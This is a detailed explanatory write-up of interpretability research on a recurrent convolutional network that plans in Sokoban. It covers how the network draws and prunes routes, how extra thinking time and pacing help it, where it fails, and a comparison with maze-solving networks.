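The network starts a route from both ends. The first layers that process the board image activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target. In the box-right channels, for example, a box activates squares to its right, and a target activates squares to its left, because a box could reach the target from there by moving right. After this stage, the plan consists of short, unconnected fragments.

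Small filters, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then lengthen the fragments. Each kernel is a 3-by-3 grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every square. If box-right is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it at the square to the left, which extends the route back from a target. Other kernels make turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from box-right to box-down. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. On a 20-by-20 level, the fragments grew to between seven and ten squares during the first four steps.

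On their own, these kernels would extend a route through walls and past targets. The early layers and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values there, which cancel the positive values the kernels spread. Together, the weights that extend a route and those that stop it encode much of how a box can move in Sokoban, namely that it moves to an adjacent square and can't enter a wall.

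A route can follow these rules at every step and still reach a dead end. The kernels that extended the route then help to remove it, because they pass on negative activations as well as positive ones. A negative value at a wall therefore spreads back along the route and weakens it square by square.

The researchers observed this in a large level they built with a fork. The route grew backward from the target and went straight at the fork, because straight extension is stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative activation then spread back towards the fork and weakened the first choice, so the route grew along the other branch until it met the fragment coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network produced a route through the wall instead of backing out of the dead end.

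To check whether this held beyond one level, they collected cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighboring square turned negative. Making the neighbor positive prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They point out that short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, including the choice between routes that both work. The evidence that negative activation prunes plans is therefore strong for distant parts of the plan and weaker for the next few moves.

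### Choosing between two equally good routes

When both routes are open, dead ends don't help the network select one. It instead uses a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which the short-term channels for different directions at the same square suppress each other and reinforce themselves. The mechanism doesn't apply to the long-term channels, so they can store a later move without interference.

A calculation with invented weights shows how this turns a small lead into a decision. Let d and r be the strengths of "down" and "right" at one square, and suppose each round changes them to

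d′ = 1.5d − 0.5r and r′ = 1.5r − 0.5d.

Each round keeps the sum the same and doubles the gap. The values start at 0.52 and 0.48, then become 0.54 and 0.46, 0.58 and 0.42, 0.66 and 0.34, and 0.82 and 0.18. After a fifth round, the value for "right" is below zero. The real network has many more connections and limits how large each value can grow, but its directions suppress each other in the same way.

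Taufeeque and colleagues tested the real mechanism on a level with one box and one target placed diagonally from it. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally long. Counting ticks from the start of the level, with three to each step, the plan developed as follows:

| Tick | State of the plan |
|---|---|
| 2 | The beginnings of both routes are visible. At the box's square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong. |
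| 3 to 5 | Straight kernels lengthen the fragments, and turning kernels carry them around the corners. "Down" gains on "right" at the box's square. |
| 6 | "Down" has won at the box's square. |
| 7 and 8 | The remaining fragments finish extending and stop at the target or at obstacles. |

The network settled on "down" because its box-down channels reinforce themselves slightly more than its box-right channels do. This is a quirk of the network's weights, and nothing about the two routes themselves favored "down". When the researchers set the connections between the two groups of channels to zero, neither route suppressed the other and both stayed active.

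The network has to choose its first action after tick 3, but in this example it did not settle on one of the two pushes until tick 6. On an open level this does no harm, since either push leads to a solution. On a level where one of the two pushes can't be undone, choosing early could make the level unsolvable.

### How much the network depends on these channels

The researchers measured the importance of the path channels with the memory ablation described earlier. The ablation replaces the values a group of channels has carried over with those the network computes from the previous step's board alone, starting with an empty memory. They report that the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent when they ablated all 59 path channels, 41.3 percent when they ablated a random 37 of them, and 10.5 percent when they ablated the 37 other channels.

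These are not percentage points. The paper defines them as drops relative to the original solve rate, and in the same appendix it gives a drop of 100 percent for an ablation that left no level solved. The intact network solves 76.6 percent of medium levels, so a drop in percentage points could not exceed 76.6. Converted to solve rates, the results are approximately:

| Channels whose carried-over values were erased | Reported relative drop | Levels still solved | Drop in percentage points |
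|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.6% | – |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32.5% | 44.1 |
| Random 37 path channels | 41.3% | 45.0% | 31.6 |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | 68.6% | 8.0 |

The last two rows compare groups of equal size, and erasing the path channels made the network fail about four times as many additional levels as erasing the other group. This is good evidence that losing the stored plan hurts performance beyond the general damage of interfering with 37 channels. By the measure C(S) from the previous section, the stored plan contributes about 44 points on medium levels.

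That figure probably understates the value of planning as a whole. The replacement values still contain whatever the network could plan from a single look at the previous board, and some of the 32.5 percent of levels it still solves may depend on these short-lived plans. But some path channels may also do other jobs, which would make the figure too high. Running the same ablation on levels that need little planning would help separate these effects.

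The 8 points lost from the other channels also need explaining. Some of the channels the researchers couldn't label seem to matter mainly on harder levels, and they suspect these hold rules of thumb for choosing between routes. They have identified how the network draws and erases routes in more detail than how it decides which ones to pursue. They don't know how it decides when to leave one box and turn to another, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changed which route the network chose, for no reason they could find.

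### The same structure in other networks

A mechanism found in one network could be an accident of its random starting weights. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore trained the same design four more times from different starting weights and searched for path channels automatically. They accepted a channel if it scored above 0.95 at distinguishing squares where a given move would happen from squares where it wouldn't, where guessing would score 0.5.

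The four new networks each had 28 to 36 channels for box and agent moves, two to five of them long-term. All four had extension kernels of the same form. The winner-takes-all pattern was clear in most of the networks but less so in the rest. In the main network, where the researchers could follow training from the start, this pattern appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of the total.

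So networks with this design, trained this way on Sokoban, tend to learn the same method. The replication compared channels and weights, which is weaker evidence than repeating every intervention in each network. It also leaves open whether other designs would learn the same method. Convolution makes it easy to spread a route from one square to the next, whereas a transformer has no built-in preference for neighboring squares.

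### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues describe the network's planning as a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. They based this on watching decoded plans form. In one level, the first plan was to push a box to a target by the shortest route, down into a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it to push it along. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. In another level, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

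The researchers also tested the network on levels unlike those in training, including one with six boxes and some with no agent on the board. The network still formed coherent plans, which they take as evidence against memorized habits. It is less clear that this is evidence for search, because the extension kernels work the same way at every square and for every box. They would draw routes for six boxes as readily as for four, whether or not the network compared those routes.

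In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. They saw the network replace one plan with another but did not find two plans present at once, or any value attached to each. They trained a probe to predict the network's own estimate of the score still to come. When the probe read the whole board, it explained more than 97 percent of the variation in that estimate, probably by counting the squares the agent was going to visit. It did worse when it read one square at a time, and they saw no sign that it was picking up the values of different plans. They also found that the network did not need correspondingly more thinking steps on levels where A* had to examine more positions.

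The 2025 paper changed the assessment because its two-route example shows both candidates present at the same time, and the network's winner-takes-all weights provide a way to choose between them. The earlier methods could easily have missed this. The box-direction probe gives one answer per square, so it would hide a tie where two routes diverge. The value probe tested for an expected score, but the network chooses by how strongly each direction is active, which the researchers compare to a value function. The comparison with A* was also weak evidence, because A* examines whole-board positions one at a time, while the DRC extends many plan fragments at once.

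Most of the people who wrote the 2025 paper had also worked on the 2024 one, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three studies, so this was not a dispute between rival groups. The view changed because of evidence from the network's weights, but how much evaluation takes place is still uncertain.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at the research organization FAR.AI, describes a network, much simpler than the DRC, that solves loop-free mazes. It marks dead ends as negative and works back from them, junction by junction, until only the correct path remains, so it never compares two working paths. The DRC's pruning is similar, and on its own it would not be search in the sense used here. But in the two-route level, neither route is a dead end, and the DRC still selects one.

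But this selection came from a built-in preference for "down", so it doesn't show that the network evaluates routes before choosing one. On ordinary levels, a route's strength does carry some information about its outcome, because walls weaken routes and the first route to connect with a target is usually selected. That is a crude evaluation, but the definition of search allows rules of thumb. In a talk on *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it "sort of a value function", which seems about right.

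The network's search is also narrower than that of a standard Sokoban program, which searches through arrangements of the whole board, including the player and all four boxes. The DRC has no single representation of a future board and handles each box separately. A push can be right for one box but make the level unsolvable for the other three. The corridor example shows that the network can sometimes detect when pushing one box would block the others, but the mechanisms found so far don't fully explain how. The evidence therefore supports a limited kind of search over routes for individual boxes. It remains unknown whether the network also compares solutions to the whole level.

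## What extra thinking time buys, and how the agent paces to get it

The DRC had a reputation as a planner years before anyone decoded a plan from it, because of how it behaved. In particular, it solved more levels when experimenters made it wait before moving. The decoded plans help explain why waiting works.

### A behavioral test for planning

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) defined planning by what an agent can do rather than by what happens inside its network. They expected an agent that plans to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

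At the time, researchers who wanted a network to plan usually built the structure of a planning algorithm into it. Guez and colleagues used ordinary components and relied on training to produce any planning. After a billion training steps, their DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of the unfiltered test levels, compared with 96 percent for a large network without memory. I2A, which simulates future boards using a learned model of the game, solved 84 percent, and a value iteration network, whose layers imitate a classical planning algorithm, solved 56 percent.

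The DRC also generalized well from few training levels and to levels with more boxes. When Guez and colleagues trained the DRC(3,3) on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for the DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer run once per move. With seven boxes on the board instead of the usual four, the solve rate fell by 3.5 points for the DRC(3,3) and by 18.5 points for the DRC(1,1).

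Researchers tested the third ability, benefiting from extra thinking time, by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Five trained networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, solved about 5 percent more of them with the extra steps. A recurrent network that stored its memory as one flat list, instead of a separate memory for each square, did not improve, so memory alone was not enough to benefit from the extra time.

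Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a procedure it could keep running to refine its answer, which they considered an essential property of planning. But their experiment couldn't rule out another explanation. Extra passes through the same layers effectively make a network deeper, and a deeper network might extract more information from the board without planning.

### What six thinking steps change

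In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on their own DRC(3,3) and found that six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percent. More steps added little, and the rate dropped slightly beyond 16. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 paper reports the same 4.7 percent increase but attributes it to showing the network the first board ten times.

A breakdown in the 2024 paper supports the figure of six steps. It compares how each medium level turned out with six thinking steps and with none:

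| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but failed without them | 6.87% |
| Failed, but solved without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher score | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same score | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower score | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

Adding up the rows gives a solve rate of 76.6 percent without thinking steps and 81.3 percent with six. The difference is 4.64 points, close enough to 4.7 to show that the published figure is in percentage points and is the gain from six steps.

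It is also a net figure, because the extra time let the agent solve 29 percent of the levels it would otherwise have failed but made it fail 3 percent of those it would otherwise have solved. Among the levels it solved both with and without the extra time, the agent was faster with it more often than slower. In one of these levels, the agent wandered back and forth across the board before its first push when it had no thinking time, but went straight to the right box when it did. In another, thinking time made the agent start with a different box and then backtrack to reach the rest.

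Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on collections of levels by other designers. Two to four thinking steps usually helped, but more did not. The network solved one of these levels with anything from 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. It isn't clear why extra thinking sometimes hurts, but training may have given the network little practice with a board that stays the same for so long.

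Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, but they were not the levels where A* had to examine more positions. This fits how the network draws routes. A long route takes more ticks to draw than a short one, even if there are few alternatives, while the number of positions A* examines depends heavily on the alternatives.

### Pushing the first box too soon

To find out which mistakes the extra time prevents, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. On these levels, the agent without thinking time put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which was also much earlier than its average for all levels.

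*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same work, adds that on levels the agent finished only with thinking time, it placed the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner than it did without that time. The result for the fourth box is nearly guaranteed, because without thinking time the agent never finished these levels. The delay to the first three is more informative. Across all levels, thinking time made little difference to when the agent placed them, but it delayed them on the levels where placing them quickly had been a mistake.

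In one of these levels, the agent without thinking time first pushes box C one square to the right. It then pushes box A towards its target, which cuts box B off from the target B needs and makes the level unsolvable. With six thinking steps, the agent pushes A to its target first, which leaves room for B, and finishes with C.

Bush and colleagues built levels to produce this mistake. Each has a corridor with a single entrance, and a box and a target at the far end. A second target is on the entrance square, with a second box beside it and the agent next to that box. One push puts the second box on the entrance target and earns a point, but it seals the corridor, so the agent can never reach the box at the far end. To solve the level, the agent must first push the second box out of the way.

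The researchers made versions with corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long, and tested their DRC(3,3) on 80 levels of each length. To solve at least half the levels at each length, the agent needed no thinking steps for 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14. Every four extra squares required about one more thinking step.

This result is hard to explain if the extra time only helps the network read the board. A longer corridor only increases the distance between its far end and the square where the agent must decide. It adds no new decision, and the right first move stays the same.

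In the levels with the longest corridors, the decoded plans show that the agent at first plans to step towards the nearby box and push it onto the entrance target. While the agent waits, its planned walking route grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When the route reaches the entrance, it conflicts with the planned push, because the agent has to walk through the square where the box would stand. The agent then changes its plan and pushes the box aside. In the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded, the agent failed every level when given no thinking steps and solved every level when given five.

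By the test for late plans described earlier, the agent's original plan in these levels had come too late.

### How plans improve with time

The same improvement appears on ordinary levels. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks. In all three layers, the plans came to predict what the agent went on to do better. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network, where the planned routes also grew longer.

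A probe can score highly even when the network's plans are poor. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe on their network without memory. It reached an F1 score of 84.5 out of 100, close to the 86.4 for the DRC, although the network solved far fewer medium levels. A rising score could therefore mean only that the network is settling on a plan, good or bad. The evidence that the plans also improve comes from the levels that the network solves only with extra thinking time.

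The benefit of thinking time appears early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode its plans and how many more medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, as one would expect if the network uses the extra time to work on these plans, though both could also have risen because the network was improving at everything.

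Taufeeque and colleagues followed their own network through much more training, comparing its solve rates with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million training steps, 3.5 percent of the full run, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it persisted on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

The researchers speculate that the network learned better rules of thumb for when to take time on medium levels, so it needed less help from them. A simpler explanation for part of the decline may be that there were fewer failures for thinking time to fix. The network failed 52 percent of medium levels after 100 million steps, but only 23 percent by the end.

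### Walking in circles

In normal play, the agent gets no free thinking steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the game has no action for standing still, so the agent can only gain time by moving. If it walks in a cycle without touching a box, the board ends up unchanged, but the network has run three more ticks for every step. A network without memory couldn't benefit from this, because if it always chose its top move, it would respond to the same board in the same way and repeat the cycle forever.

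Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on the medium levels, counting overlapping cycles as one. Most began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete and a wrong push can do the most damage.

They then compared the plans during cycles with plans at the same point in other episodes where the agent was not in a cycle. This comparison used hard levels:

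| | During cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan at the start | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Gain in F1 score per step | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves 60 percent faster while the agent paces. The researchers take this as evidence that pacing helps the agent plan. The effect was just as clear on medium levels, where the plan improved by 1.40 points per step during pacing and 0.84 otherwise.

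Plans in cycles improved by 0.96 points per step and the others by 0.60, but the plans in cycles also started lower, at 51 out of 100 rather than 68. They had about 49 points left to gain, while the others had about 32, so both improved by about 2 percent of the remaining distance per step. Pacing gives a poor plan more time to develop before the agent moves a box, but it doesn't seem to make the network plan any faster than its starting point would predict.

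This comparison also can't show what causes the cycles, because difficult levels might produce both poor plans and aimless walking. To test whether the agent paces to gain thinking time, the researchers gave it that time directly and checked whether it still paced.

Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 percent of the cycles in the first five steps. In a second experiment, the researchers let the agent play until it was about to begin a cycle, then gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have lasted. This removed 82 percent of the cycles. In at least 60 percent of cases, the agent then spent at least 30 steps passing through the same positions as it had after the original cycle. This suggests that the agent uses the cycles as time to think.

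### Making it cheaper to stand still

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks with a fifth action that leaves the agent where it is. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the network. They trained each version for 800 million steps, from three different sets of starting weights.

The agents stood still more often when the penalty for doing so was lower. The total number of steps they spent standing still or walking in cycles fell only slightly. Standing still had replaced much of the walking in cycles, which suggests that the two serve the same purpose.

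The researchers describe the networks' performance as similar, but the share of medium levels solved dropped from 70 to 60 percent, twice the gain from six thinking steps. The networks therefore differed in more than how they waited, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of waiting.

The constant total is also a little surprising, because if an agent gives up points to gain time, it would make sense for it to take more time when the penalty for doing so halves. The researchers expected the total to stay constant because every step still carries a penalty, so the agent should finish as soon as it can. The experiment is good evidence that the agents use standing still as a substitute for pacing, but weaker evidence that they wait for the right length of time.

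Some cycles probably have nothing to do with planning. After six thinking steps, about a quarter of the early cycles remained, and about 40 percent remained in the smaller DRC(1,1). In one level with two equally good paths, the DRC(3,3) walked three steps along the right path, came back, and took the left path. This counts as a cycle but looks more like a change of plan than a pause. The agent also walks in circles until time runs out once a level is locked, and the researchers excluded those cycles from the experiment on standing still.

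Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing "purposeful", which the evidence supports only in the sense that training favored pacing because of the time it provides. They trained a probe to detect from the network's activations whether the agent was in a cycle, and its F1 score was only 31, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. They concluded that the network probably doesn't represent that it is pacing.

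### The price of a pause

More pacing isn't always better, because six steps of it lower the agent's score by 0.6 points. Whether those steps are worthwhile depends on how much they raise the chance of solving the level.

The simplest calculation counts only the 10-point bonus for finishing. A pause then breaks even when

0.6 / 10 = 6 percentage points

is the increase in the chance of solving the level. The measured gain from six thinking steps was 4.7 points, so by this calculation the agent would be right not to pause.

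But a locked level costs more than the missed bonus. The agent goes on paying for its steps until time runs out, for a total of 12 points. A level solved in 30 steps costs only 3. Solving a level instead of locking it is therefore worth 10 + 9 = 19 points, even without counting the points for individual boxes, and the break-even gain falls to

0.6 / 19 ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

Medium levels usually take more than 30 steps. The network's average score on them was 4.52. If it typically gets two or three boxes onto targets in the levels it fails, that average implies about 50 steps for the levels it solves. At 50 steps, solving is worth 17 points more than locking, and the break-even gain is 3.5 percentage points.

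Both figures are slightly too high, because pausing doesn't lower the score on a level that the agent fails anyway. The level ends after 120 steps whether the agent spent the first six pacing or pushing. If we count the penalty for pausing only on levels that the agent solves, the break-even gain drops to just under 3 points, and a gain of 4.7 is well above that. Judged by total score, then, the agent paces too little on medium levels, and six more steps of pacing would raise its score if they helped as much as free thinking steps do.

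Training did not maximize the total score, however. It used the discount of 0.97 per step, which makes delay much more expensive. For a level solved in 30 steps, the discounted bonus is worth 4.01 points and the discounted penalties come to 2.00, for a net value of 2.01. With six steps of pacing first, the net value is 1.12. A locked level is worth −3.25. If p is the chance of solving the level without the pause and q is the chance with it, the pause breaks even when

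q · (1.12 + 3.25) = p · (2.01 + 3.25), so q ≈ 1.2p.

The pause must therefore raise the chance of solving the level by a fifth, from 76.6 percent to about 92 percent. Counting the points for individual boxes would raise the requirement further, since the pause delays those too.

| What the calculation counts | Gain needed to justify six steps |
|---|---|
| Finishing bonus only | 6 points |
| Bonus and step penalties | 3.2 points |
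| Bonus and step penalties, discounted as in training | about 16 points |
| Measured gain from six thinking steps | 4.7 points |

So this haste is a mistake when judged by total score, but reasonable by the measure used in training. It seems even more reasonable on unfiltered levels, the kind the network trained on. The network already solves 99.3 percent of unfiltered test levels, so pausing on every one could gain at most 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the gain needed to justify pausing under any of these calculations.

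The step penalty may matter less than the discount. Guez et al. and Bush et al. both report a penalty of only 0.01 per step, a tenth of the one used here, with the same discount of 0.97. The penalty for six steps would then total 0.06 points before discounting. Yet their networks also moved too soon, and Guez et al. measured about the same gain from thinking time. With a discount of 0.97, a six-step delay shrinks all later rewards by 17 percent, however small the step penalty is. The three groups' setups also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

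These calculations assume that the agent pauses on every level. It would do better to pause only on levels where moving too soon is risky. If its first push without a pause would make the level unsolvable, pausing is worthwhile as long as it gives the agent a reasonable chance of solving it.

On the corridor levels, Bush and colleagues' agent could stand still, and waiting three steps would have lowered its score by 0.03 points. Yet without forced thinking steps, it sealed most of the longest corridors with an early push. Such haste may be sensible as a general habit, but on these levels it was an error at every discount rate used here, because the agent gained one point immediately and gave up the bonus and the other box.

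The network would have to pause before the conflict at the entrance appears in its plan to avoid this error. The conflict appears only once the route from the far end reaches the entrance, and by then an agent that didn't wait has already pushed the box. The network would need an earlier sign that it should wait, such as a box or target that the plan hasn't yet connected to anything. It tends to pace when its plan is poor, which suggests that it has learned to respond to some sign of this kind, but not reliably enough to pause on every level that needs more time.

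## Where the Sokoban planner fails

Thinking time lets the agent solve many levels that it would otherwise ruin with an early push, but about one in six medium Boxoban levels goes unsolved both with no thinking steps and with six.

The network may fail some levels only because it needs more thinking time. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues gave their network up to 128 thinking steps on levels from outside Boxoban. It solved one level only with 32 or more steps, and another only with 128. On two others it found decent partial solutions but failed at every setting, so those failures must have a cause other than the plan forming too late.

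### Levels from outside Boxoban

The trained network can't play on a larger board. Its convolutional layers work on a grid of any size, but the output stage after them expects activations from exactly 100 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes that predict the next action from each square. They combined the average prediction, the strongest prediction and the share of squares with a positive prediction to choose a single move. The new output stage has 135 parameters instead of about 800,000. They left the convolutional layers, which do the planning, unchanged.

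They tested this version on a public collection of levels, most of them by human designers, and allowed 1,000 steps on the large ones:

| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side longer than 10 squares | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

The share of levels solved falls as the levels grow. More surprisingly, the network solved fewer than half of the levels in the first row, which are a size it was trained on. This is well below its result on medium Boxoban levels.

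Results for the separate level sets suggest that difficulty matters more than size. The network solved 53 of the 61 levels in a set made for children. In Sokoban Jr. 1, it solved 14 of the 19 levels with both sides longer than 10, but it solved none of the 40 levels in Nabokosmos, where no level has both sides that long. It solved none of the 192 levels in six of the sets, which the researchers also found hard. The largest levels it solved cover 378 squares, nearly four times the area of a training level.

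Thinking time made little difference here. Of the 1,164 levels in the breakdown by set, the network solved 314 without thinking steps and 341 with the best number of thinking steps for each set. Even that small gain is overstated, because the best number was chosen after seeing the results.

### Errors from the new output stage

Some of these failures may have nothing to do with the plan. On medium Boxoban levels, the new output stage picked the same action as the original network only 77.9 percent of the time. If each step had that chance of matching independently, the two versions would agree throughout a 30-step solution in

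0.779³⁰ ≈ 0.0006

of cases, or fewer than one in a thousand. The modified network still solves hundreds of levels, so most mismatches must be harmless, such as walking left and then up instead of up and then left. But a single mismatch beside a box can lock a level.

All three rows of the table therefore probably understate what the planner can do, and the 45 percent figure is the hardest to interpret. The original output stage can handle a 10-by-10 board, so a fair test would be to run both versions on the 486 smaller levels, adding walls to fill out the smallest boards. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop from Boxoban comes from unfamiliar puzzles and how much from the probes.

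The problem doesn't affect failures on Boxoban levels, where the network used its original output. It makes the successes on large boards more impressive, because there the network had a less accurate way of turning plans into moves.

### Why long routes fade

Taufeeque and colleagues built a series of zig-zag levels to isolate the effect of route length. The agent has to push boxes through a row of vertical lanes, from the left side to targets on the right. The levels are simple, and a larger board just has more and longer lanes. The network solved every level up to 15 by 15, which has five lanes, but failed from 16 by 16 upwards however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole route.

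In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trace such failures to how strongly the network represents its plan. When they enlarged the forked level they had used to study dead ends, the network solved it at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. On the largest version, the activations that mark a route faded after 10 to 15 squares.

This explains why extra thinking steps don't help. They provide the ticks that a long route needs, but if each square passes on less activation than it received, the signal eventually becomes too weak to extend the route, and more ticks don't strengthen it. In training, the weights only had to be strong enough for the short distances on small boards.

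The researchers then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory, including the extension kernels, by 1.2. Without retraining, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the forked level up to 40 by 40. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

A simplified calculation shows why the factor has to be chosen carefully. Suppose each square passes on 80 percent of its activation, and scaling the weights multiplies that share directly:

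| Scaling factor | Share passed on per square | Strength after 15 squares | Strength after 40 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 5.5 | 93 |

The 80 percent figure is invented, and the real network limits how large its activations can grow, but its behavior follows the same pattern. At 1.4, the network could no longer back out of a loop in its plan for the 40-by-40 level, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step. One possible reason is that routes that no longer fade also resist the negative activation that normally prunes them.

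According to the paper's main text, the network solves the 40-by-40 level with a scaling factor of 1.4. In the appendix, it solves the level at 1.2 and fails at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct. Even with scaling, routes fade again on much larger levels.

The repair also helps to separate the planner's errors from those of the probes. The scaled network used the same 135-parameter output stage, which was evidently accurate enough to carry out a long route once the plan contained one, so the failure at 16 by 16 came mainly from the plan. Fading doesn't explain why the limit falls exactly at that size, though. The route through five lanes must be much longer than 15 squares, so the agent presumably gets through smaller zig-zags by extending its plan as it moves.

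The network can also choose a worse route because its activation is stronger. In another experiment, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the researchers left three squares to fill on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play the shorter route usually connects first, so this error is rare, and it leads to extra steps rather than a failed level.

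### Endless loops

In one medium training level, the agent tries to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes the first box on, pushes it off again to make room for the second, and keeps swapping the two indefinitely. The reward for placing a box and the penalty for removing one cancel out, so the agent loses points overall.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a problem Gerald Sussman described in 1973, in which a planner that works on its subgoals one at a time can undo the first while achieving the second. The comparison fits because the DRC plans a route for each box separately. The network usually resolves such conflicts, and the researchers report that loops like this are rare.

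Circling in locked levels loses the agent almost no points compared with other moves, though it looks like a breakdown. The agent can't end the level early, and every move carries the same penalty. It can gain points only from boxes that can still reach a target. The researchers excluded some cycles from the experiment on standing still, and these occurred after the last box the agent placed, which suggests that it often collects those points before it starts circling.

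They describe the agent as seeing that the level is locked, but the circling alone doesn't establish this. An agent might also circle because it has no route left to follow, without representing that the level is locked. Tracking the network's estimate of the score still to come would help test this. If the network detects the lock, the estimate should drop sharply after the push that locks the level, including on levels where the lock is less obvious than a box in a corner.

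### Changes that the planner handles

Bush and colleagues found that their own DRC handles several changes that were absent from its training. They gave five examples of each kind of change and decoded the network's plans as they developed.

The network still formed plans when the board had extra boxes or no visible agent. But on some boards without an agent, the finished plan vanished many steps later. The researchers have no explanation for this.

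The researchers also changed the walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another route in all five examples. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the network switched to it in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for alternatives.

The mechanisms found in the other DRC would produce the same asymmetry. A new wall adds negative activation, which erases the old route. Removing a wall doesn't weaken the old route, which continues to suppress alternatives. Missing a shortcut is fairly harmless because it only adds a few steps, whereas the network could fail the level if it missed an obstacle.

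These results are weak evidence of reliability, because the researchers built the levels by hand to make plans easy to see, and five examples can't establish a success rate. The small drop that Guez and colleagues measured with seven boxes is better evidence about extra boxes. So the planner seems to handle extra boxes much better than longer routes.

### Maze networks that can run for longer

Mazes are a simpler test of whether more computing time lets a network solve larger problems, because they have no boxes or irreversible moves. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested DT-Net, a recurrent network trained only on 9-by-9 mazes. With 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze up to 99 by 99. The DRC fails this kind of test at 16 by 16.

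The network also fails when the mazes change in other ways. In every training maze, the start was at a dead end. When the start could be anywhere, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes dropped from 100 to 72 percent, and it stayed at about that level on larger mazes. The training mazes also had no loops. Adding loops reduced accuracy sharply, and running the network beyond 30 iterations didn't help.

DT-Net fails on mazes with loops because it has learned an approximation of dead-end filling, the method described earlier for loop-free mazes. A loop has no dead end, so this method leaves it in the answer. Across 143,000 mazes, DT-Net gave the same answer as dead-end filling 98.8 percent of the time, including when that answer was wrong. It has learned only an approximation because dead-end filling works from any starting square and DT-Net does not.

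The comparison also suggests why DT-Net scales so much better than the DRC. To fill a dead end, a network only has to check the squares next to each square to decide whether it is blocked. Because the network can make that decision afresh at every square, it doesn't need a signal that stays strong over the whole length of a route, as the DRC does.

When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on mazes that included some loops, overall accuracy rose a great deal, but the networks became worse at solving larger mazes. They suggest that DT-Net's failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A method that works only on loop-free mazes explains the failures just as well, without any assumption about the network's goal.

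*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) later tested whether DT-Net's answers last by rerunning the published network on 32 mazes of each size. The network solved every 9-by-9 maze by iteration 25 and still had the right answer at iteration 120. On average, the answer for a square last changed at iteration 6.2 in 9-by-9 mazes and 19.7 in 33-by-33 mazes. Larger mazes took longer, but extra iterations did not make the answers worse. The DRC, by contrast, gets slightly worse beyond 16 thinking steps.

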